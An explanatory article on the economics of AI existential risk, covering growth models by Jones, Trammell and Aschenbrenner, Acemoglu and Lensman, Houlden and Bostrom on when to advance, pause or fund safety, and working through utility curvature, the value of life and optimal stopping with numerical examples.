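# Mitigation spending alongside AI investment as societies grow richer

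## The choice between advancing AI, holding back and paying for safety

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence treat it as a technology that may greatly raise incomes but may also end in catastrophe. A society able to build it can go ahead, hold back for some years or permanently, or go ahead while spending part of its income on making the technology less dangerous. The danger here is existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this term for the risk that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. That would include an engineered disease that left no survivors, but not a terrible war from which people eventually recovered.

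Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put the general question to his field first. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asked how the theory of economic growth changes when new technologies can save lives or take them, as well as raise consumption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, turned to dangers that could bring down civilisation as a whole: Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, named nuclear war, extreme climate change and runaway AI. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, joined him for the later versions of that paper. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, then took up AI directly and asked when a society should press on and when it should stop. Two years later came the companion question of what to pay for safety if AI is coming anyway, which is the subject of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should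 We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

### The budget

Suppose a society has income y in a given year and divides it among consumption c, investment in AI a, and mitigation m:

y = c + a + m

Mitigation is spending, or consumption given up, to lower the risk of a technology that the society uses. A society that abstains sets AI investment, a, to zero. If it goes ahead without precautions, a is positive and mitigation, m, is zero. If it goes ahead with precautions, both are positive. The mitigation share, s, is m divided by income, y. With an income of 100, consumption of 80, AI investment of 17 and mitigation of 3, s is 3 percent. An extra unit of mitigation must come from consumption or AI investment, and if it comes from AI investment, the society is paying for safety and also holding back a little.

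AI investment lowers consumption today, raises income later and is assumed to increase the risk of human extinction. Mitigation also lowers consumption today, but its only return is a lower risk of extinction. Economists usually model the choice as if a single imaginary planner made it for everyone, which leaves out rivalry between firms and countries.

Published models rarely let the planner divide income freely among consumption, AI investment (a) and mitigation (m). In his 2023 paper, Jones lets the planner choose how long to run AI but leaves out safety spending. In his 2025 paper he takes AI as given, so the planner divides income only between consumption and mitigation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology improves on its own and have the planner choose what fraction of attainable consumption to keep. The consumption given up covers both paid services, such as monitoring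 for new pandemics, and bans on risky production methods. A rule that keeps a profitable AI system off the market for a year therefore counts toward m, though it would not appear in government accounts. They also point out that many efforts to prevent catastrophe target smaller harms too, which makes m hard to measure. Work that makes an AI system more reliable could be counted under either a or m.

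### How danger adds up over time

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A world with a 1 percent chance of destroying itself in the coming year has a hazard rate of about 0.01 a year. If the rate stays constant for T years, the chance of surviving them all is

S = exp(−δT)

At 1 percent a year for ten years, S is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. This is slightly less than the 10 percent you get by adding the annual risks, because a catastrophe can happen in year eight only if none happened in the first seven years. At the same hazard, the chance is 63 percent over a century and approaches certainty as the period lengthens.

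If the hazard shrinks fast enough, there is a chance of never having a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over all future time and call the total cumulative risk, X. The chance of never having a catastrophe is exp(−X). If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls each year by 2 percent of its current level, X is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the chance of lasting indefinitely is about 61 percent. Even a severe hazard can leave decent odds of survival if it is temporary. X is not itself a probability, and for a constant hazard, however small, it is infinite, so the probability of surviving indefinitely is zero.

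How much holding back can achieve depends on where the risk comes from. State risk comes from having a technology or being in an exposed condition, and it builds up over time. Countries with nuclear arsenals, for example, run some risk of nuclear war every year they keep them. Transition risk comes from each advance to something new, such as switching on the first AI system that its makers could not overpower. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, where "step risk" is another name for transition risk, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk. A strike is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could. Transition risk has no such general link to time, and whether a slow transition is safer than a quick one depends on the particular danger.

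If AI poses only transition risk, a society can avoid it by never making the transition. Under state risk, a society that stops advancing still faces today's hazard for as long as it holds back. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise the growing literature on this trade-off for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, which cannot be right if any risky technology already exists. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk. That seems right for losing control of a new kind of system, but less so for misuse, because an AI that can help someone design a pathogen is a danger for as long as people can get hold of it.

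### What extra consumption is worth

To compare a richer life with a greater chance of no life at all, economists need a scale for both. They use a utility function, u(c), which assigns a level of wellbeing to each level of consumption and gives death the value zero. The usual family is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

where θ, the curvature, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. (Some papers write γ.) With θ = 2 the formula becomes u(c) = ū − 1/c. With θ = 1 it turns into the logarithmic form, u(c) = ū + log c. The constant ū is there because life has to come out better than death: without it, −1/c would make every life worse than none.

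Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar under logarithmic utility and cuts it to a quarter when θ is 2. Over large changes in income, the two cases differ in kind, not just in degree. The figures below set present American consumption at 1 and use the values of ū that fit Jones's 2023 calibration to the United States, which are 7 for θ = 2 and 6 for logarithmic utility.

| Consumption | Utility with θ = 2 (7 − 1/c) | Logarithmic utility (6 + log c) |
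|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.69 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 8.30 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 10.61 |
| without limit | approaches 7 | grows without limit |

When θ = 2, the wellbeing that consumption can bring has an upper limit. Someone at today's American average is already at six-sevenths of that limit, so AI-driven growth can add at most the remaining seventh. With logarithmic utility there is no limit, and each doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69.

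Neither function is very reliable at incomes far from those people have actually had. The constant of 7 implies that life is worth no more than death at one-seventh of American consumption. Jones puts that consumption at about $40,000 a head, so the break-even point is roughly $5,700 a year. A great many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. At the high end, nobody has observed how people value a hundredfold rise in income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of θ from macroeconomics. This lies between the values in the two columns and, like any θ above 1, still implies a ceiling.

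### The value of a statistical life

The comparison also needs a figure for survival. The value of a statistical life is the sum people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. It doesn't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Suppose each of 100,000 drivers would pay $142 for a road barrier that removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average the barrier would prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists the same figure, $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012.

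Jones's 2023 paper values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times a year's consumption. The multiple is uncertain. In 2025 Jones put American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower the multiple to about four and a half, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use four for the group of countries advanced enough to deploy dangerous technology.

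How the multiple changes with income matters more than its exact size today. In symbols it is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. Dividing by u′(c) turns wellbeing into money, and dividing by c expresses the money in years of consumption. With θ = 2 this works out to ūc − 1. At today's consumption it is 6, at double 13, and at four times 27. Under the logarithm v is simply ū + log c, and the same two steps take it from 6 to 6.7 and then 7.4. It rises in both cases, but at very different speeds.

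The reason is that as people grow richer, they give up less of value by spending a dollar, while the year of life it helps to buy remains at least as good. Hall and Jones (2007) used this idea to explain why health spending takes a growing share of income. They compared another year of life with a third car or another television, since extra years lose their appeal much more slowly than extra goods, if at all.

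Official guidance assumes that the value of life rises more slowly with income than the theory implies. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* adopted an income elasticity of 1.0, so a 10 percent rise in real income raises the value of a statistical life by 10 percent and it stays the same multiple of income. Starting from today's American average, the same rise would increase the value of a year of life by about 12 percent under the logarithmic function and about 23 percent under the θ = 2 function. The rise in the official figure since 2012 is not evidence of the true elasticity, because the department calculates the figure from prices and incomes using an elasticity it has already assumed.

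The most that people would pay to reduce a risk can be estimated by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the size of the reduction. In the 2025 paper, Jones uses this method to value avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000, though people could spread the payment over time, since it protects decades of life. The calculation applies a figure derived from tiny risks to a much larger one. It also treats extinction only as a large number of individual deaths. Jones concedes in the 2023 paper that many people would not regard a one-in-ten chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population.

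### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"Safety gets cheaper as we get richer" could mean several things, some of which can be true while others are false. The cost of abstaining is what a society loses by not advancing AI, measured in money, welfare or years of life. The price of safety is the resources needed to reduce risk by a given amount, and the burden of safety is that price divided by income. The mitigation share, s, is what the society chooses to spend, which depends on how much safety people want as well as on its price.

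A hypothetical country shows how these can differ. Its income is 100 now and 400 a generation later, while its population stays the same. At each date it faces a one-off extinction risk of 2 in 10,000. A basic safety programme would halve the risk, and an extra programme would halve the remaining risk. Both programmes cost twice as much at the later date because the technology has become more complicated. People have 40 years left to live, value future years as much as present ones, and have the θ = 2 utility function. An income of 100 represents today's American level. AI investment is zero to keep the calculations short.

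| | Income 100 | Income 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the basic programme | 2 | 4 |
| That price as a share of income | 2% | 1% |
| Willingness to pay for the basic programme | 2.4 | 43.2 |
| Price of the extra programme | 4 | 8 |
| Willingness to pay for the extra programme | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| What the country buys | basic only | both |
| Mitigation share, s | 2% | 3% |

The willingness to pay is calculated from the value of life. At an income of 100, forty years of life, each valued at six times annual consumption, are worth 24,000 for the whole country, so cutting the risk by one in ten thousand is worth 2.4. At an income of 400, the multiple rises to 27 and the total to 432,000, so the same cut is worth 43.2. The basic programme now takes half as large a share of income, but the country spends a larger share on safety overall because it now wants the extra programme too.

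The result depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility and everything else unchanged, the richer country would pay at most 5.9 for the extra programme, which costs 8. It would therefore buy only the basic programme, and s would fall to 1 percent.

Measuring the loss from holding back in money can also mislead. Suppose AI could double the country's income at either date. Holding back would forgo 100 a year at the earlier date and 400 at the later one, so the loss in money quadruples. In welfare, with θ = 2, the doubling would add 0.5 at the earlier date (from 6 to 6.5) but only 0.125 at the later one (from 6.75 to 6.875), so the loss shrinks to a quarter. With logarithmic utility, the loss is 0.69 at both dates. If the AI would also have cured diseases, the country loses years of life too, and these become more valuable as it gets richer.

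## Growth models of what is lost by holding back

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones models a society with an AI system that it can switch on and later switch off. While the system runs, consumption per person grows at a fast rate, g, and the society faces a chance δ of extinction each year. Switching the system off ends both the growth and the danger. The planner chooses only T, the number of years the system runs. If the planner holds back by choosing a smaller T, the society loses the growth that more years of use would have brought.

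### The stopping rule

Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The society takes a single gamble, which it survives with probability exp(−δT), and then enjoys the higher consumption c = c₀ exp(gT) forever. Its expected welfare is

EU = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀ exp(gT))

where c₀ is consumption at the start, N is the population and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future wellbeing. N and ρ only scale the total up or down, so they have no effect on the best T. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to T to zero gives

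−δ + g × u′(c) × c / u(c) = 0

and therefore

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c). Running AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g in every later year, but it also brings a chance δ of losing all those years. The planner keeps running AI as long as g is larger than δ × v(c). Since v(c) rises as people get richer, the expected loss from the same hazard grows until it equals g.

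Jones starts from a v of 6. He sets g at 10 percent, five times the American average over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. For δ he tries 1 and 2 percent a year, values he describes as "completely made up".

With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, the planner stops the system when v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility v is 6 + log c, so log c must rise by 4. That takes 40 years and multiplies consumption by about 55, roughly three times the growth in American output per head since 1870. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33 percent. With θ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times its starting level. The planner then stops the system after about 4.5 years, and the risk of extinction over that period is 4.4 percent. With θ = 3 the system runs for 2.4 years and the risk is about 2 percent.

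Doubling the hazard to 2 percent lowers g/δ to 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches AI on, even with logarithmic utility. The optimal period of AI use therefore falls from 40 years to zero between two hazard rates that nobody could tell apart in advance. The result also depends on the starting value of life, v. If v starts at 4.5, roughly the multiple implied by Jones's later consumption figure, the rule allows noticeably more risk.

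| | Starting from v = 6 | Starting from v = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility, δ = 1% | 40 years, 33% risk | 55 years, 42% risk |
| θ = 2, δ = 1% | 4.5 years, 4.4% risk | 6.9 years, 6.7% risk |
| Log utility, δ = 2% | no use | 5 years, 9.5% risk |
| θ = 2, δ = 2% | no use | 0.9 years, 1.7% risk |

Making AI much safer can raise the total risk of extinction, because the planner chooses to use it for longer. Under logarithmic utility, the rule makes the accumulated hazard, δT, equal to 1 − 6δ/g. Cutting δ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent therefore raises the accumulated hazard from 0.4 to 0.94, as the planner runs the system for 940 years instead of 40. The total risk of extinction rises from 33 to 61 percent, though the planner is still better off because of the enormous gain in consumption. With θ = 2, the same improvement lengthens use to 27 years but lowers the total risk to 2.6 percent.

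Jones also considers a system that stays on permanently, carries a one-time extinction risk at the start, and raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The largest risk worth taking is 35 percent when θ is 1.01, which is almost logarithmic, 4.9 percent when θ is 2, and 1.9 percent when θ is 3. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the limit at θ = 2 would rise only to 7.1 percent, or one in fourteen. This is because only a seventh of maximum wellbeing is left to gain, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that anyway, once future years are discounted. Under logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it counts against using logarithmic utility for such extreme cases. All these limits consider only consumption, and they rise steeply if AI also lengthens lives.

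### Poorer and richer societies

To isolate the effect of income, take an AI that permanently doubles consumption but carries a one-time extinction risk, p. The society breaks even when

(1 − p) × u(2c) = u(c), so p = 1 − u(c)/u(2c)

With the utility functions fitted to Jones's calibration, p is 1/(14c − 1) for θ = 2 and 0.693/(6.693 + log c) for logarithmic utility, where c is consumption and c = 1 is again today's American average.

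| Consumption before AI | Largest risk worth taking, θ = 2 | Largest risk worth taking, log utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 ($10,000) | 40% | 13.1% |
| 0.5 ($20,000) | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| 1 ($40,000) | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| 10 ($400,000) | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 ($4 million) | 0.07% | 6.1% |

Richer societies accept less risk in both columns. With θ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption from today's level cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about eleven, while with log utility it cuts the risk by only a quarter. The 40 percent figure for the poorest society is not very reliable, because the θ = 2 function undervalues life at low incomes.

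The stopping rule has the same pattern. With θ = 2 and a hazard of 1 percent, the planner stops AI once consumption reaches 1.57 times today's American level, wherever the society starts. A society at a quarter of the American level would run AI for 18 years and accept a total risk of 17 percent. A society at ten times the American level would never switch it on, though under logarithmic utility it would run AI for 17 years.

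Jones infers that people in the poorest countries, or on low incomes in the United States, would be more willing than the rich to gamble their lives for much higher living standards. But with AI, nobody can take that gamble alone. If AI would double everyone's consumption at a 5 percent risk of extinction, then with θ = 2 people who consume less than about $60,000 a year would gain from going ahead and those who consume more would lose, a conflict that a planner who looks only at the average would miss.

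Averages also don't show who receives the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes a household that cannot buy the shares that would pay off if AI displaced it, such as founders' stakes and holdings in companies not yet listed on a stock exchange. The household can veto AI by permanently giving up a fixed fraction of its consumption. If it is sufficiently averse to risk, its fear of losing income outweighs its hope of gaining it. Suppose AI is equally likely to double or halve a household's consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and θ = 2, utility rises to 6.5 or falls to 5, an average of 5.75, compared with 6 if nothing changes. This household would prefer to hold back even if AI could not kill anyone. If it could buy the missing shares, it could insure itself against displacement and would have much less reason to veto AI.

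### Money, share of income and welfare

In the earlier example of a country whose income quadruples, the loss from abstaining rose in money but fell in welfare when θ was 2. As a share of income, it stayed constant, because doubling income adds 100 percent at any level. This assumes that AI multiplies income by the same factor everywhere. If a rich economy had already exhausted many of the uses of AI, its loss would shrink as a share of income too.

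The welfare gain from doubling consumption is u(2c) − u(c), which is proportional to c^(1−θ). The welfare lost by abstaining therefore falls as people get richer only if θ is above 1, meaning that utility is more curved than logarithmic utility. The loss stays the same if θ equals 1 and rises if θ is below 1.

The acceptable risk can still fall when the welfare gain is constant, because the planner weighs that gain against everything extinction would destroy. With log utility, the gain from doubling consumption stays the same as consumption rises, but the life at stake becomes better. With θ = 2, the life at stake also improves a little, but the gain from doubling drops from 0.5 at c = 1 to 0.05 at c = 10. Most of the planner's growing caution then comes from the shrinking gain from more consumption.

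If θ is 1.5, the central estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, and a year of life is again worth six years of consumption today, the largest risk worth taking for a doubling falls from 8.9 percent at today's income to 2.5 percent at ten times that income. With θ = 0.5, the acceptable risk instead rises from 12 to 20 percent. Jones, like much of macroeconomics, concentrates on values of 1 and above. Within that range, richer societies are more cautious about any given extinction risk, but how much more is very uncertain.

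### Poor people and weak systems

People sometimes argue that holding back makes little sense while technology is primitive. They might mean that people are poor, so growth is worth a great deal to them, or that early AI systems are weak, so refusing to use them avoids very little risk. Income enters the stopping rule through v(c), and the danger of the system enters through δ.

The table below separates them, using θ = 2 and an AI that adds 10 percent to consumption for each year of use. The poorer society has half of today's American consumption and the richer one has twice as much. The weak system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, and the powerful one has a 2 percent chance. Each entry is δ × v(c), the cost of the extinction risk from one more year of use, as a percentage of consumption.

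| | Weak system | Powerful system |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer society | 0.25% | 5% |
| Richer society | 1.3% | 26% |

Only the richer society with the powerful system faces a cost above the 10 percent benefit, so only it should stop. The weak system is worth running even for rich people, and the powerful one is worth running if people are poor enough. A country that grows rich while its AI stays weak gains little reason to stop. If AI becomes powerful within a few years, a country can have reason to stop before its incomes have risen much.

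Jones keeps δ the same for every year of use, so the system is no more dangerous on the last day than on the first, and his planner switches AI off because people have become rich. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the danger grow with the system's capability. Gan models a company whose AI advances over 18 months from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI during that period is 75 percent, a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By the end, without the protection of safety research, the monthly hazard is about 57 times a proposed limit of roughly 1 percent.

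In a model like this, the case for abstaining changes from month to month even though incomes hardly move, and the timing of a pause matters too. Gan counts both state risk and transition risk, and a pause stops only the transition risk. Slowing down is worse than pausing in one respect, because the same advances take more months, which adds state risk without reducing transition risk.

An early pause therefore avoids little danger while it lasts. It is mainly useful for preparing for stronger systems, provided that people use the time for safety research. Gan points out that later research may be more productive and that its results have less time to go out of date before the most dangerous stage. But a company that waits for those advantages faces the earlier hazards without protection, and a late pause cannot undo a risk already taken. The weakness of early systems is a good reason not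 to give up their benefits just to avoid the hazard they pose themselves, but it does much less to justify postponing preparation.

### If growth continues without AI

In Jones's first model, growth ends when the planner switches AI off. This exaggerates the loss from holding back, since rich economies grew for a long time without advanced AI. In the EA Forum post *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, Tom Houlden (2024) lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year whenever AI is off. He also spreads the risk over the years of use. With near-logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent hazard, the optimal period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15.

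Ordinary growth works against AI in two ways. A year of AI now adds only the difference between the two growth rates. Extinction would also destroy a future that was going to improve anyway. For logarithmic utility, writing g₀ for growth without AI, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

With a discount rate of 4 percent, the left side starts at 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 and the right side is 8, so the planner stops when log c reaches 1.5, which takes 15 years. With θ = 2 and the same rates, the planner would have run AI for 4.5 years in Jones's version but now never switches it on. Houlden likewise reports that ordinary growth rules out AI altogether in some of his cases. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI raises growth to 30 percent, because 2 percent is small by comparison.

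Houlden also looks at temporary abstention, in an exercise where AI would bring 30 percent growth and a six-month pause lowers its annual hazard from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent in the discounted value of the future. In the other cases the pause lowers welfare, because the loss from delaying very fast growth by half a year outweighs the benefit of the small reduction in risk.

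Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling as the pause lengthens. If it fell by 10 percent a year, a five-year pause would reduce a hazard of 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. His original results supported a pause only when the hazard fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he added a correction. His code had stopped at local optima, which are better than nearby alternatives but not necessarily the best overall, and the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the published table missed. The table should therefore not count as evidence that long pauses are rarely justified. The correction does not affect the results on ordinary growth or the fixed six-month pause.

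The assumption that time alone makes AI safer favors pausing, as Houlden acknowledges. He expects a pause to help only if people also invest in safety research. If nobody does that research, a society that pauses gives up growth and later faces the same hazard.

### Waiting in order to learn

Jones's planner knows the hazard from the start. In reality, people disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, and waiting may help to settle that question. Holding back therefore has a benefit that the stopping rule leaves out.

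Suppose AI would permanently double consumption from today's American level, but there is a one-in-five chance that it is a dangerous kind rather than a harmless one. The dangerous kind has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone when people switch it on, so the overall risk of extinction is 5 percent. With θ = 2, this is below the break-even figure of 7.7 percent, so a planner would go ahead if the only chance to do so were now. Suppose instead that the planner could wait, and that ten years of study would reveal which kind it is. The planner would then use the harmless kind and reject the dangerous one. With a discount rate of 2 percent a year, the expected utilities, averaged over all future years, are as follows.

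| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Never use AI | 6.00 |
| Use AI now | 6.18 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then use AI | 6.14 |
| Wait ten years, learn which kind it is, then decide | 6.33 |

The gain from ten years of successful study is far larger than the small loss from ten years of delay without an answer. This planner would wait up to 41 years for a definite answer. With logarithmic utility the limit is about 22 years, because the delayed consumption is worth more. So a gamble can pass the break-even test and still be worth postponing.

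In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this sort of learning across a whole economy. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, and if it does, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot go back. Society starts with a belief about the chance of such a disaster and becomes more optimistic with each year without one.

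In their numerical example, that chance begins at 20 percent. They got this figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to account for lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The planner lets the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first, and the others gradually follow.

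If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 percent. In Jones's stopping rule, by contrast, faster growth always makes AI more attractive. The slower adoption follows from the assumption that a more productive technology does proportionally more harm when misused, so faster growth enlarges the damage that society cannot undo. Faster growth also shifts more of the technology's total benefit into the distant future, so a delay of a few years forfeits a smaller share of it. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

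Acemoglu and Lensman assume that utility is linear, so an extra dollar is worth the same to the rich as to the poor. Their case for going slowly therefore does not rely on the diminishing value of consumption, which makes Jones's planner cautious. It does rely on disasters that society survives, such as disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks. Extinction would be more irreversible than any of these, which strengthens the reason to wait. But the argument that society learns by waiting is less convincing for extinction, because decades without harm from today's systems would be little evidence about a much stronger system that nobody has yet built.

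They also assume that knowledge arrives at the same rate however widely people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only through use. If regulators learn this way, slow adoption delays the discovery as well as the benefits, and faster adoption is generally better. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. The objection is strong for harms like these, which appear gradually and leave time to respond. It is weak for extinction, because the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself, though using weaker systems might still reveal warning signs before stronger systems arrive.

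In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also at MIT, describe a company that learns in both ways, by expanding a technology and by letting time pass at its present scale. Expansion is irreversible, so learning by doing may lock in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting postpones the gains from a good one. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later, and this option is valuable even when expansion looks worthwhile on present evidence.

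Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that a regulator set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as new evidence comes in. The regulator works out the path it would choose with its own information, and the company may stay below that path but not exceed it. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may be too eager because it captures much of the gain or escapes part of the harm. If even such a company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something discouraging, and its restraint helps everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however strong its appetite for risk within the range they allow. They also show that if people can make a dangerous technology safe over time, and find this harder at a larger scale, a speed limit gives them time to do it as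 well as time to learn.

The speed limit need not be strict. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, which called for a pause in giant AI experiments, now seems premature. By the time of their paper, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and continued expansion had taught people a great deal. That is some evidence that learning by doing did little harm while systems were comparatively weak. But a risk can be real without materialising, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether a pause was a bad choice on the evidence of 2023. It also does not follow that the next increase in scale will be equally safe.

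## When the loss from holding back is counted in years of life

If AI brings only higher consumption, richer societies have reason to be more careful with it, at least when θ is 1 or more. That reason can largely disappear if AI also cures disease. The gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life, so the falling value of extra consumption is no longer a reason to hold back.

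Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of dying this year without AI. With AI, her chance of dying from ordinary causes falls to 0.5 percent, but there is also a 0.4 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Her total risk is about 0.9 percent, so she is safer with AI, however rich she is and whatever the curvature of her utility function. Any extra consumption is an added benefit. In Jones's formula, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−(δ + m)T), where δ is the yearly risk that AI kills everyone and m is the yearly death rate from ordinary causes. Only the sum of δ and m matters to the individual. Placing a higher value on life doesn't change the comparison, because it raises the value of both the years gained and the years lost.

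### Jones's calculation with lower death rates

In Jones's model of a one-time extinction risk, AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. He then assumes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He chose the halving as an illustration rather than estimating it from medical evidence. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

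| Curvature, θ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Raising θ from 2 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk by more than half when AI brings only growth, but hardly changes it when AI also saves lives. Even when θ is 2, most of the acceptable risk in the second case comes from longer life. Jones's planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, plus the death rate. A steady level of wellbeing is therefore worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of it, at the old death rate of 1 percent, and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or 66.7 years, at the new rate of 0.5 percent. A planner who cared only about length of life would accept a 25 percent risk, since three-quarters of 66.7 is 50. Faster growth adds four percentage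 points when θ is 2.

Caring more about the future normally makes extinction look worse. If AI makes consumption infinite at once but doesn't change death rates, lowering the discount rate from 1 to −0.45 percent reduces the acceptable risk at θ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. (The rate can be negative because it is net of births.) But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. With births unchanged and fewer deaths, the population grows faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future gives that growth great weight.

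The 91 percent figure depends heavily on the discount rate. Jones chose a rate just above the point at which the value of the future becomes infinite, and a rate of zero would give about 52 percent. He also offers a simpler case without endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

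### Launching superintelligence now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption out and asks what would give people alive today the longest lives. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease must decide whether to have. The patient will die without the operation, and likewise about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use.

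He puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

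(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent

Even with a 90 percent chance of extinction, people would have an expected 140 years left instead of 40. The result depends heavily on how large a medical breakthrough is assumed. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall to one-third.

### How long to wait

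A choice between now and never leaves out the option of launching later, when the system may be safer. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk declines. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

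p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If people have 40 years left on average, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. The best wait is then eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. At the moment of launch, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, each losing an 81 percent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two percentage points.

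Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, waiting achieves too little, so it is best to launch at once. If it falls by 90 percent a year, most of the risk is gone within 1.3 years.

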